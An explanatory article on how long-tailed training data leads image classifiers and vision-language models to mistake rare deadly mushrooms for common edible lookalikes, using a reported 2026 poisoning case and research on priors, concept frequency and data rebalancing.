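# How training data dominated by common harmless lookalikes leads classifiers to miss rare hazards

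## Rare dangers that resemble common harmless things

Programs that identify things from photographs sometimes mistake a dangerous thing for a harmless lookalike. China's state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), reported such a case in November 2026. In July, a family in Guizhou province reportedly used an AI tool to identify some wild mushrooms and got the answer "non-toxic". They cooked and ate the mushrooms, and all three were poisoned. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* ("Extremely unreliable! Using AI to identify whether mushrooms are poisonous is very risky"; 张 and 胡, 2026) did not name the tool or establish why it erred, and the experts interviewed spoke about AI tools in general. Xu Peng, a computer scientist at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that AI is essentially a probability model, so it is now very often right but never certain to be.

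It is also unclear where the poisoning happened. 小央视频's *用AI识别蘑菇是否有毒靠谱吗* (2026), from CCTV's short-video account, added that the family's nine-year-old boy had acute liver failure and spent eight days in intensive care. Those details match 长江日报's *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026), which the Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily had published on 5 July. In that story, the mushrooms closely resembled termite mushrooms, a prized edible kind, but contained amatoxins, the poisons of the deadliest *Amanita* species. The boy recovered. 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026), from the health service of the People's Daily, places what seems to be the same family in Wuhan, though its headline mentions a four-year-old girl instead of the boy described in its text. Guizhou's broadcaster carried the newspaper story on its website, which may be why the case was linked to that province.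 The accounts also differ on whether the tool said the mushrooms were safe or, as in the Wuhan version, gave no warning of poison.

### How a program names a mushroom

The simplest program of this kind is an image classifier. Its makers collect photographs, label each one (with the name of a species, for example) and use them to train a model, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. The model gives each photograph a score for every label on a fixed list. Training goes through the collection repeatedly, adjusting the numbers so that the right label would score a little higher next time. Nobody tells the model that a ring on the stem matters. It tends to learn to respond to the ring if doing so helps it label the training photographs correctly, but it may not if something easier, such as the colour of the cap or the leaves on the ground, works nearly as well.

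Given a new photograph, the trained model converts its scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The program returns the label with the largest share and shows the user that share as its confidence. The model divides the shares only among the labels on its list, so it may still give a listed name to a photograph of an unlisted mushroom. A confidence of 95 per cent does not guarantee that such answers are right 95 times in 100, and someone has to check this against known cases. The calculation may also ignore whether a species is poisonous. The experts whom 张 and 胡 consulted described a tool that compares the user's photograph with labelled ones, chooses a species, and only then looks up whether that species is poisonous.

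An image-text model learns from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One part of such a model turns a picture into a row of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training makes the numbers similar when the picture and text belong together and dissimilar when they do not, as *LiT* (2021), a paper on a variant of the method, explains. To identify a mushroom, a user supplies candidate names, and the program picks the name whose numbers are closest to the picture's. The wording of the candidates affects accuracy: *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023) reports that one version scored 64.18 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000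 categories, when given bare names, and 66.92 per cent when the names were set in the phrase "A photo of a ...". A user can include a deadly *Amanita* among the candidates without training CLIP specifically to recognise it, but how well CLIP matches a picture to that name depends largely on how many web pictures had the name beside them and whether those captions were correct.

A chat model that accepts photographs converts the picture into numbers that a language model can process together with the user's question, then writes its answer a piece at a time. It need not provide a list of species or a confidence figure. An answer such as "this looks like a termite mushroom, which is edible" can sound equally confident whether the model's internal odds were nearly even or strongly favored one answer.

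Early chat models were poor at exact names. *Finer* (2024) found that they did well on broad groups such as birds and coarse ones such as owls, but much worse on finer categories in the same images. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found them far behind CLIP and traced the gap mainly to training data. The models still contained the information needed for the right answer, but their accuracy on a class correlated closely with how much of that class was in their training data. *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) showed that by the end of the year newer models matched or beat a CLIP-style model on one image collection. Results that old are weak evidence of how good the tools of 2026 are. The link between accuracy and training data matters for mushrooms because a species that people seldom photograph and name leaves few examples for any of these programs to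 learn from.

### Common classes, rare classes and two kinds of error

Collections of photographs are usually long-tailed, meaning that a few "head" classes supply most of the examples and many "tail" classes supply only a handful each. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 350,000 observations of fungi, most of them from Denmark, from twenty years of records. The 2,427 species with fewer than five observations in the training portion were moved into a separate set. On the remaining species, the best model named about 70 per cent of the test items correctly, a figure raised by its results on common species. When each species was scored separately and given equal weight, the same model reached only about 40 per cent, on a measure that also lowers a species' score when the model wrongly gives its name to other fungi.

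Recall, the share of a class's true members that a system labels correctly, can reveal failures that overall accuracy hides. If 990 of 1,000 photographs show edible termite mushrooms and 10 show a deadly *Amanita*, a program that always answers "termite mushroom" is right in 99 per cent of cases, but its recall for the *Amanita* is zero. Each of its ten errors is a missed hazard, a hazardous item labelled as harmless. The opposite error, a harmless item labelled as hazardous, is a false alarm.

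Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse. Picek and colleagues write that a false alarm "at worst means an empty basket", but if an amatoxin mushroom is missed, there are few later chances to discover it. Deng Youping, the paediatrician who spoke about the Wuhan case to 人民日报健康客户端, explained that cooking and drying do not destroy the poison. Deng said that vomiting usually starts six to twelve hours after the meal, and that the patient may then seem to recover for a day or two while the liver is failing. The boy's liver tests were only mildly abnormal on admission, but one liver enzyme later rose to more than a hundred times its normal level.

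Rarity and danger are separate properties. A hazardous class is one whose members can do serious harm if someone mistakes them for something harmless, and a harmless lookalike is a class that resembles it but does no comparable harm. Neither definition depends on how common the class is. Liu Yu, a mushroom researcher in Beijing, told CCTV that China has roughly 4,000 recorded species of large fungi, of which about 1,000 are edible and 400 to 600 are poisonous, so most obscure species are probably not among those listed as poisonous. Some poisonous species are also familiar, such as the red and white fly agaric, which people often photograph. Picek and colleagues mark each observation as poisonous or not according to its species, regardless of how often that species appears. They mark every inedible species as poisonous because those can also cause serious illness.

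A method that raises recall across all rare classes may mostly improve recall for the harmless ones, and a classifier can still miss a hazardous species that has thousands of training examples. The worst case is a dangerous class with few examples that closely resembles a harmless class with many.

### Four causes of a missed hazard

At least four different faults can cause a classifier to label a dangerous mushroom as harmless. The user sees the same answer each time, but each fault has to be prevented differently. One pair of mushrooms can illustrate them all. Wang Shouxian, head of a research station for edible fungi, described to 张 and 胡 a deadly white *Amanita* with a ring around its stem and a cup at its base. The similar-looking white termite mushroom has no ring, and a long root-like extension runs from its base down to the termites' nest.

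The model may give the harmless class too high a starting probability. For example, a model trained on 2,000 photographs of the termite mushroom and 20 of the *Amanita* might still learn what a ring and a cup look like. A user then sends a blurred picture that shows either a ring or a torn cap edge. The picture looks slightly more like the *Amanita*, but the model still favours the termite mushroom because that was the right answer a hundred times as often in training. Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with new evidence, gives the exact size of this effect. In a wood where termite mushrooms outnumber the *Amanita* by a hundred to one, the termite mushroom is the better guess about the species. The training frequencies mislead the model when they differ from the proportions where the user is. Removing those frequencies from the model's scores, or adding what is known about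 the place and season, can correct the starting probability without changing what the model has learned about rings and cups.

The model may instead never have learned the features that distinguish *Amanitas* from termite mushrooms. From 20 photographs, it may have learned little more than a white cap on a white stem. It would then classify even a sharp side view of an *Amanita*, with the ring and cup visible, as a termite mushroom. Correcting the model's expectation of how common each mushroom is helps little here. Because the model cannot distinguish the two, the correction would raise false alarms about as readily as it caught *Amanitas*.

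The set of very rare species that Picek and colleagues put aside shows this fault almost in isolation. No species in it had more than four training observations, so none could crowd out the others. The best method still named only 21.8 per cent of the test items correctly. It used BioCLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on pictures of living things, to turn each photograph into numerical features, then compared these with the average for each species' few examples. The same procedure with CLIP's features was correct for 7.2 per cent. The examples and the rule were the same, so the threefold difference comes from the features. The features don't explain every remaining error, since some photographs may have been too poor to settle the species and there were a great many names to choose from. More pictures of the rare class help with this fault, as does training that gets more out of the few there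 are.

A model with neither of these faults might accurately give the termite mushroom a probability of 80 per cent and the *Amanita* 20 per cent. The program reports only the most probable label as its answer, and a user who reads nothing else eats a mushroom with a one-in-five chance of being deadly. A tool that picks a species first and then looks up whether it is poisonous can do worse. If an edible species has 40 per cent and two poisonous ones have 35 and 25, the tool reports the edible species, although the mushroom has a 60 per cent chance of being poisonous. More training would not fix this, because the decision rule treats all errors as equally bad. A better rule weighs the harm of each error and might warn the user at 20 per cent, or even at 2 per cent. The benchmark that Picek and colleagues built includes a task that penalizes mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one much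 more heavily than the reverse.

Finally, the photograph may not show the features that tell two mushrooms apart. A picture from straight above shows a white cap but not the ring beneath it or the cup at the base, and the cup stays in the soil if the picker snaps the stem. Wang's other example is a poisonous mushroom that closely resembles the oyster mushroom but glows at night, which no daytime photograph can show. Deng said of the Wuhan case that the angle and light of a picture affect the result. Training cannot recover a feature that is missing from the image, and the model's expectation affects the answer most in these cases, because nothing in the picture contradicts it. The user has to supply more evidence, such as a side view, the whole mushroom dug up with its base, or the spores under a microscope. For one of their test sets, Picek and colleagues took the species names from DNA.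 If no more evidence is available, the program can abstain, which means that it does not name the mushroom and sends the user to an expert.

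## Why scraped images and text hold few examples of many rare hazards

An image-text model can learn to recognise a poisonous mushroom from a photograph only if someone takes the photograph, posts it and writes the right name beside it. Each of these steps is less likely for a rare species. Few people come across one, and a walker who does may caption the picture "mushroom in the woods", which links it only to the general word. A picker who mistakes a false morel for an edible one may post it under the wrong name.

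Captions leave out a great deal even for common subjects. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines these omissions in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The word "black" appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION's captions, but wording that could teach a model about time, such as "before a game", makes up only about 0.2 per cent of the data. More captions written in the same way would have the same gaps.

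### Counting a concept in the captions

Concept frequency is the number of pretraining examples in which a given thing appears. Pretraining is the long first round of training on general material. Concept frequency is easy to count in a labelled collection, but LAION has captions instead of labels, and people call the same thing by many names. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, found a way to count using only the captions. For the version of LAION with 400 million image-caption pairs, the captions take up about 60 gigabytes, compared with roughly 10 terabytes when the pictures are included.

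For each concept, they asked ChatGPT for the common ways of referring to it, such as "Panthera tigris" for "tiger". A program then found every caption containing any of the names. This also picked up tiger sharks and the golfer Tiger Woods, so they gave each caption to a second language model, Llama 2, with a definition of the animal, and asked whether the word in the caption referred to it. They threw out the captions that failed and counted the rest. They checked the filter on 32 picture-caption pairs for each concept, trying different definitions until more than 85 per cent of the captions it kept were relevant.

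That check finds captions that were counted by mistake, but not pictures whose captions used a name missing from the list or no name at all. The result is therefore a count of named pictures, the kind an image-text model learns names from.

Parashar and colleagues counted the 1,000 categories of ImageNet in this way and found a long tail of rare ones. Models trained on LAION were more accurate on the categories with more captions. CLIP showed a similar pattern, although OpenAI trained it on a private collection. CLIP models reached up to 80 per cent mean accuracy on ImageNet but scored under 10 per cent on more than ten of its categories, including the night snake, a small North American species. GPT-4V and LLaVA, two chat models of the time, also failed to recognise it. The night snake poses no serious danger to people, so this example shows that rarity alone can cause models to miss a category.

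The names given to categories were part of the problem. Parashar and colleagues raised the accuracy of CLIP-style models without retraining by giving them the most common synonym for each category. "ATM", for example, is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine". They also cite earlier work in which common English names of species worked better than Latin ones. A mushroom identification tool that gives its model only scientific names may therefore draw on fewer training examples of rare species than it could.

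Some collections had already tried to even out the numbers. OpenAI gathered CLIP's data with a list of 500,000 search phrases and aimed for roughly equal numbers of image-text pairs for each. Meta followed the same plan for a later model, MetaCLIP, and published statistics for the phrases. Each phrase could contribute at most 20,000 images, which limited pictures of common things but could not supply missing pictures of rare ones. The average was only about 1,200 images per phrase, and over half the phrases had fewer than 50, including "gyromitra", a genus that includes poisonous false morels.

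The gyromitra figure covers only one word, and pictures captioned "false morel" would fall under a different phrase if the list had one. Phrases also overlap. "Sneaker" and "running shoes" each had their own allowance, so shoes could take up twice the intended space. True morels are a popular food with several common names, and they probably have far more captioned pictures than their poisonous lookalikes.

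### What ten times as many pictures buys

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) made the most extensive early measurement of how accuracy depends on concept frequency. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests appeared in five pretraining collections, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in the caption and a separate image-recognition program also found it in the picture. Checking both mattered because captions often don't match their pictures. In 5 to 36 per cent of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

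They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: 10 CLIP models and 24 that generate images from text. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a classifier this means

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of examples of the concept, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. Multiplying n by ten adds exactly 1 to the logarithm, so it adds b percentage points to the accuracy, whatever n was before.

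Suppose b is 8 points and a model is 20 per cent accurate on a mushroom species with 50 pictures. (Both figures are invented, and the real slope varies between models.) The expected accuracy is 28 per cent with 500 pictures, 36 with 5,000 and 44 with 50,000. Gaining the first 8 points takes 450 extra pictures, while gaining the last 8 takes 45,000. Doubling the pictures adds only about 2.4 points. Pictures of rare species are therefore unusually valuable, since adding 450 of a species that has 50 should help as much as adding 450,000 of one that has 50,000.

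This last step assumes that adding pictures of one mushroom has the same effect as moving from a rare concept to a common one. The published line compares different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. A rare snake, for instance, may be small and brown, with many relatives that look similar. Udandarao and colleagues found that the line remained for a model trained without the 50 million pairs most similar to the test pictures, so near-copies of the test items do not explain it. It also remained for models trained on 30 million artificial pairs, which had a deliberately different mix of concepts from the web's. This makes it less likely that natural difficulty accounts for the whole trend.

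The Let It Wag! test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by as much as 20 percentage points, although the gap seemed to narrow for larger models.

A controlled study found that CLIP depends less on class frequency than the evidence above might suggest. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with ordinary classifiers that choose from a fixed list. For each class, the study measured accuracy and how often the model gave that class as its answer, correctly or not. CLIP's accuracy followed class frequency less closely than the ordinary classifiers' did, and the number of times CLIP gave each answer hardly followed frequency.

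Much of the difference comes from how the two kinds of model are trained. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with every label, so it weighs rare labels against all the common ones at every step. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same batch. In one of the collections, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a web collection has far more than 1,000 classes. CLIP therefore compares a rare class with most of the common ones only occasionally. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of labels at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

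The protection fails when examples are extremely scarce. Wen and colleagues cut some classes to one picture or none in a collection of about 450,000, and a CLIP model trained from scratch on it failed on those classes too. It did much better with a text component already trained on a larger collection. Models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs could hardly tell their worst classes from most other classes, whereas those trained on 400 million or more confused them mainly with a few close neighbours. A deadly mushroom and its edible double are likely to be such neighbours.

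The two 2024 results are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy across many concepts with similar counts, which smooths out the differences between them. Wen and colleagues looked at ImageNet's classes one by one, where frequency is only one of several influences on accuracy. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which no number of pictures will separate. Concept frequency therefore predicts well how rare classes do as a group, but much less well how a model will do on one particular mushroom.

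### Rebalancing the collections

Builders of newer collections often thin out the common concepts before training. Under MetaCLIP's rule, the chance of keeping an example is

min(1, t/n),

where n is the number of examples of the concept and t is the cap. With a cap of 20,000, a concept with 2 million captions keeps one in a hundred of them, and a concept with 50 captions keeps all 50. The imbalance between the two falls from 40,000 to 1 to 400 to 1. The rule is still in use: *MicroCLIP* (2026), published in October, applies it to microscope images with a cap of 5,000. Its makers also added rotated and mirrored copies of images from sparsely represented groups.

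*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) applied the idea to a chat model that accepts pictures. Because captions may be wrong or missing, it instead used MetaCLIP to find the concepts closest to each picture, then sampled rare concepts more heavily to build a set of 85 million pictures. This can make an uncaptioned photograph of a rare mushroom more likely to be included, but only if MetaCLIP already recognises the mushroom. If MetaCLIP mistakes a false morel for a morel, the photograph counts as a morel.

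The clearest recent test is *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DynamiCS, sorts pictures by appearance into about 50,000 clusters. It draws from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's size raised to the power 0.2, so a cluster a thousand times as large as another supplies only about four times as many pictures. It draws some pictures from small clusters more than once, and it draws a new sample for each pass through the data.

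Compared with random sampling on the same data and with the same amount of training, DynamiCS raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 31.9 to 42.1 per cent on LAION and from 35.5 to 46.5 per cent on DataComp, another web collection. ImageNet scores rose by about five points on each. In a smaller trial, the power of 0.2 gave the highest accuracy on the rare concepts, at 20.2 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent when every cluster supplied the same number of pictures and 13.4 per cent with random sampling.

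Liang and colleagues also compared their models with earlier ones that use the same type of image network:

| Model | Rebalancing of the training data | ImageNet (%) | Let It Wag! (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | By search phrase | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | None | 67.1 | 39.1 |
| MetaCLIP | By search phrase, with a cap | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| DynamiCS, trained on LAION | By cluster | 67.5 | 45.5 |
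| DynamiCS, trained on DataComp | By cluster | 72.6 | 52.0 |

The table shows progress, but the cause is unclear because these models differ in training data and training length as well as in rebalancing. OpenAI's CLIP had a gap of 30 points between the two tests, wider than Udandarao and colleagues had reported. The best model in the table still has a gap of more than 20 points.

Rebalancing also raises accuracy on some subjects and lowers it on others. In the DataComp comparison, accuracy rose from 50.7 to 65.2 per cent on a test of 200 bird species but fell from 83.7 to 74.7 per cent on a test of car models. The gain on birds is encouraging for identifying mushrooms, but lookalikes are a problem for this method because every picture in a cluster has the same chance of selection. The deadly *Amanita* and the white termite mushroom are likely to land in one cluster when a program sorts by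 appearance. If they do, DynamiCS scales both by the same factor, so termite mushrooms that were a hundred times as common before would still be a hundred times as common afterwards.

Developers can also generate examples, but rare concepts are scarce in generated data too. *PolyGen* (2026) trains on entirely synthetic pictures and captions, and it still needed MetaCLIP's rule to thin the common concepts. Removing duplicates and applying the rule reduced 100 million generated captions to 13.1 million. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) found that image generators fail more often to combine two concepts in one picture when the concepts are rare in their training data. In 2024, Parashar and colleagues could not get the generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL to produce a night snake. A generator trained on few pictures of a rare *Amanita* might leave out the mushroom's ring or cup, and a classifier trained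 on its output would then learn the wrong appearance for that species.

The makers of the leading commercial chat models keep their training collections private, so outsiders cannot count how often each mushroom species appears in them. The best clue is that public collections resemble one another. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept counts in four public collections and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the collections differed greatly in size and filtering. A species that is rare in one web collection is therefore likely to be rare in another, unless the makers of the other collection deliberately searched for it.

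### Facts that few texts mention

A chat model also needs facts that no photograph shows, such as whether a species is poisonous. It learns most of these by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and being adjusted slightly each time. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, explains that a few mentions of a fact may teach a model little because the expected adjustment towards the fact is proportional to how often it appears, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it.

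A model can also do well on average by learning what usually comes next. If most sentences about white woodland mushrooms go on to discuss cooking, a model that predicts cooking will usually be right, and the few sentences about liver failure will hardly change its average error. Unfamiliar names add to the difficulty because language models split rare words into fragments, so a Latin species name may become a string of pieces with no clear meaning of their own.

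To learn that a species is poisonous, a model depends on texts that mention the species and the poison together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied such pairings with trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. That is roughly ten points for each tenfold increase, much like the relation for images. When few documents mentioned both names, the number that mentioned only one did not explain accuracy.

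They also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They picked questions at random, deleted the relevant documents from a training collection and trained a new, smaller model on the rest. On questions that had originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full collection. People who were given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

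A mushroom could appear in thousands of photo captions and species lists, enough for a model to learn its name, while few writers mention that it is poisonous. The model might then correctly identify the mushroom in a photograph but suggest a recipe for it.

Newer models store far more facts, but they still have trouble recalling rare ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of late 2025, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts.

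Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited. When it had to answer at once, it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had stored, against 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Letting it reason first raised recall by about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that a model may give a wrong answer while assigning a small probability to the right one. Rewarding the model when it happened to answer correctly made it do so more reliably, but this cannot work for a fact the model never gets right.

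Calderon and colleagues also found that models could often pick the right answer from a list when they could not produce it unaided. So a chat model that fails to mention poison when someone asks how to cook a mushroom might still correctly answer a direct question about poisonous lookalikes. These studies used trivia and encyclopedia facts, so applying their results to mushroom poisons is an inference. Tests based on Wikipedia may also overstate how well models know local species, since a species that appears only in regional field guides could be much rarer in training data than anything on Wikipedia's least-visited pages. Of the two gaps, missing toxicity facts are easier to fill because a developer can give the program a table of poisonous species, though the table is useless if the program has the wrong name.

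### Whether the dangerous species is the rare one

People seem to photograph the fly agaric often. Bay Nature, a Californian magazine, reported that it was the most-observed species in a January mushroom survey. The magazine said the top five species were popular because they are eye-catching and easy to find from a trail. One regional survey is thin evidence, but the result is unsurprising for a mushroom famous enough to have an emoji. A plain white *Amanita* is much easier to mistake for food, but few people would stop to photograph one.

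Picek and colleagues assembled FungiTastic from about 630,000 photographs in the Atlas of Danish Fungi, to which members of the public send their finds. Experts identified the species. The main part of the collection holds about 346,000 observations of 4,507 species, an average of 77 per species. The very rare species that Picek and colleagues set apart have only about five photographs each.

Picek and colleagues also made a smaller subset from six genera that contain many lookalikes and interest people as food. They include *Amanita* and *Agaricus*, the genus of the button mushroom. The 253 species in this subset average 143 observations each, nearly twice the average in the main part of the dataset. People in Denmark, at least, seem to pay more attention to groups in which a mix-up could be deadly than to most fungi. But the average covers both edible and poisonous species, and a few popular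 species may account for many of the observations.

It also cannot show which member of a lookalike pair is more common, which matters more for missed hazards than whether poisonous species are rare in general. A deadly species with 1,000 photographs is still at a disadvantage if its edible double has 50,000, while one with only 100 is not outnumbered if its double has 20. Because every FungiTastic record includes a species name, a developer can count the records for both species in each known pair before training a model.

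The answer for a given pair may differ between collections. Picek and colleagues warn that collectors favour certain species and areas. Termite mushrooms grow from termite nests, which Denmark does not have, so even this large Danish collection is of little use for the pair of mushrooms in the Wuhan case.

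## How unequal class counts turn doubt into a confident harmless label

Suppose a photograph, x, shows either a deadly mushroom, D, or its edible double, E. Bayes' rule for the deadly species is

P(D | x) = P(x | D) × P(D) / P(x).

P(D) is the prior, the probability of the deadly species before anyone examines the photograph. P(x | D) is how probable such a photograph would be if the mushroom were deadly. P(D | x) is the posterior, the probability of the deadly species after combining the photograph with the prior. The edible species has the same formula with E in place of D. Dividing one formula by the other removes P(x), which is hard to calculate, and leaves

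P(D | x) / P(E | x) = [P(x | D) / P(x | E)] × [P(D) / P(E)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times better the photograph fits the deadly species than the edible one. The second is the prior odds, and multiplying the two gives the posterior odds.

In an invented example, a slightly blurred photograph fits a deadly mushroom species 20 times better than its edible lookalike, but the model trained on 1 deadly mushroom for every 200 edible ones. The posterior odds that the mushroom is deadly are 20 × 1/200 = 0.1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. The program reports "edible, 91 per cent" for a photograph that looks much more like the deadly species.

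If the user's woodland has 1 deadly mushroom for every 10 edible ones, the odds that the mushroom is deadly should be 20 × 1/10 = 2, a probability of 67 per cent. The more probable label has changed, even though the photograph and the evidence the model extracts from it are the same.

With the training counts, a photograph must fit the deadly species more than 200 times better than the harmless one before the model labels it deadly. With the proportions in this woodland, the threshold would be 10. The training counts therefore change the label from deadly to harmless for every photograph with a likelihood ratio between 10 and 200. They matter most when the picture leaves some doubt, since a sharp side view with a ratio of 10,000 would still give the deadly species a probability of 98 per cent.

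Real collections can be more unequal than this. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), an entry in a snake-identification contest, reports 6,472 training images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest, a ratio of nearly 1,300 to 1.

### How the counts get into the scores

Nobody types a prior of 1 to 200 into the program. The model picks it up because of the way training penalizes errors. A classifier first gives each class a raw score, called a logit and written z here. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes,

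p(D) = e^z(D) / (e^z(D) + e^z(E)).

Training penalises the model using cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The penalty is 0.01 if that probability was 99 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent.

To reduce the penalty, training on each photograph pushes the logit of the correct class up and the logits of the other classes down. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the size of these pushes. In ordinary training, the upward push is 1 − p, where p is the correct class's current probability, and the downward push on each other class equals that class's own probability.

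Imagine a collection of 100 deadly and 20,000 edible mushrooms. Twenty of the deadly ones and 200 of the edible ones have the same kind of blur, and the model cannot tell these 220 photographs apart. (That is 20 per cent of one class and 1 per cent of the other, so the likelihood ratio is again 20.) The model has to give all 220 the same probability p of being deadly. The pushes on the deadly logit balance when

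20 × (1 − p) = 200 × p,

which gives p = 20/220, or 9 per cent. This is the answer from Bayes' rule with the training counts as the prior.

The same thing happens with any number of classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, treat the softmax output as an estimate of the posterior in the training data, which is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y) for each class y. Taking logarithms gives

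z(y) = log P(x | y) + log P(y) + c,

where c is the same for every class. The logarithm of each class's frequency is therefore part of its logit. In the mushroom example, the deadly logit minus the edible one is log 20 − log 200, or 3.0 − 5.3 = −2.3. The deadly species has a handicap of 5.3 on every photograph, sharp or blurred, which a developer can remove after training by adding 5.3 back.

This result is exact only if the model's probabilities match the true ones for the training data, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) tested how far a real network departs from it. They used CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with pictures removed to make the counts unequal. In their version, the largest class had 200 times as many pictures as the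 smallest. They averaged the network's probabilities over the training pictures to find the prior it had in effect learned. That prior gave common classes more probability than their share of the pictures, and the other classes less. The handicap on a rare mushroom may therefore be larger than its count suggests.

The derivation applies to classifiers that score every label for every picture. CLIP does not do this, and Wen and colleagues found that its answers follow the class counts much less closely. Chat models learn to predict text with the same softmax and cross-entropy, so they start out more likely to produce wording that often accompanies pictures of white mushrooms. Later training that rewards good answers can change that likelihood, which makes it hard to estimate from counts alone.

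### What else goes wrong with few examples

So far only the model's prior has been wrong, but unequal counts can also make the likelihood ratio it computes from the photograph wrong. Menon and colleagues point out that most training pictures show common classes, so most updates lower a rare label's score and few raise it. In the imagined collection, the model could learn what the deadly species looks like from only 100 of the 20,100 photographs in each training pass.

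Zhao and colleagues list the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training on two long-tailed collections. On ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 categories with 5 to 1,280 pictures each, accuracy was 64.0 per cent for classes with more than 100 training pictures, 33.8 per cent for classes with 20 to 100 and 5.8 per cent for classes with fewer than 20. On iNaturalist 2018, which covers 8,142 species, the same type of network scored 72.2, 63.0 and 57.2 per cent. The accuracy lost on rare classes therefore varies widely between collections.

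How well the network recognises a class also depends on how much that class looks like others. The black swan is one of the rare classes in ImageNet-LT, yet the network recognised 80 per cent of its test pictures, probably because few other birds have black feathers and a red beak. The Appenzeller, a Swiss dog, had plenty of training pictures, but the network recognised only 47 per cent of its test pictures because it looks so much like another breed, the Entlebucher. A deadly white mushroom that looks like an edible one is hard to recognise for the same reason, and it may also have few training pictures.

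Some researchers have looked for the fault in the network's last layer, which multiplies the picture's features by a list of weights for each class to produce that class's logit. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) explain in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* that cross-entropy always rewards a higher logit for the correct class. Common classes supply most of the examples, so their weights grow larger and their probabilities end up close to 100 per cent.

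But whether rare classes get smaller weights depends on the training method. Menon and colleagues trained the same network with two standard methods for adjusting its weights, momentum and Adam. Larger classes had larger weights with momentum, but with Adam, weights were either unrelated to class size or larger for rarer classes. The two networks had similar error rates when every class counted equally, so small weights can't be the main reason that networks do badly on rare classes.

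The weights of rare classes can also become identical to one another, which Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, call minority collapse. They analysed a simplified network in which the features of each training picture could take any values, within a limit on the total size of features and weights. With equal class counts, the best solution spreads the classes' weights as far apart as possible. With unequal counts, the common classes account for most of the penalty, so the best solution separates them at the expense of the rare ones. As the imbalance grows, the rare classes' weights move closer together, and their calculations showed them merging at a finite ratio. (Their mathematical proof covers only the limit of an infinite ratio.)

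The same thing happened with real networks trained on two collections of ten classes each. In another experiment, the number of pictures of each rare class stayed at five or six while the number of pictures of common classes increased. Accuracy on the rare classes had fallen by the time the ratio reached 1,000 to 1. Collecting more photographs of edible mushrooms could therefore make a classifier worse at recognising the deadly ones.

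After a collapse, the network gives all the rare classes equal probabilities whatever the picture shows, so it could not tell a deadly species from an equally rare harmless one. The collapse does not explain why the network would confuse the deadly species with a common lookalike, because the rare classes merge only with each other.

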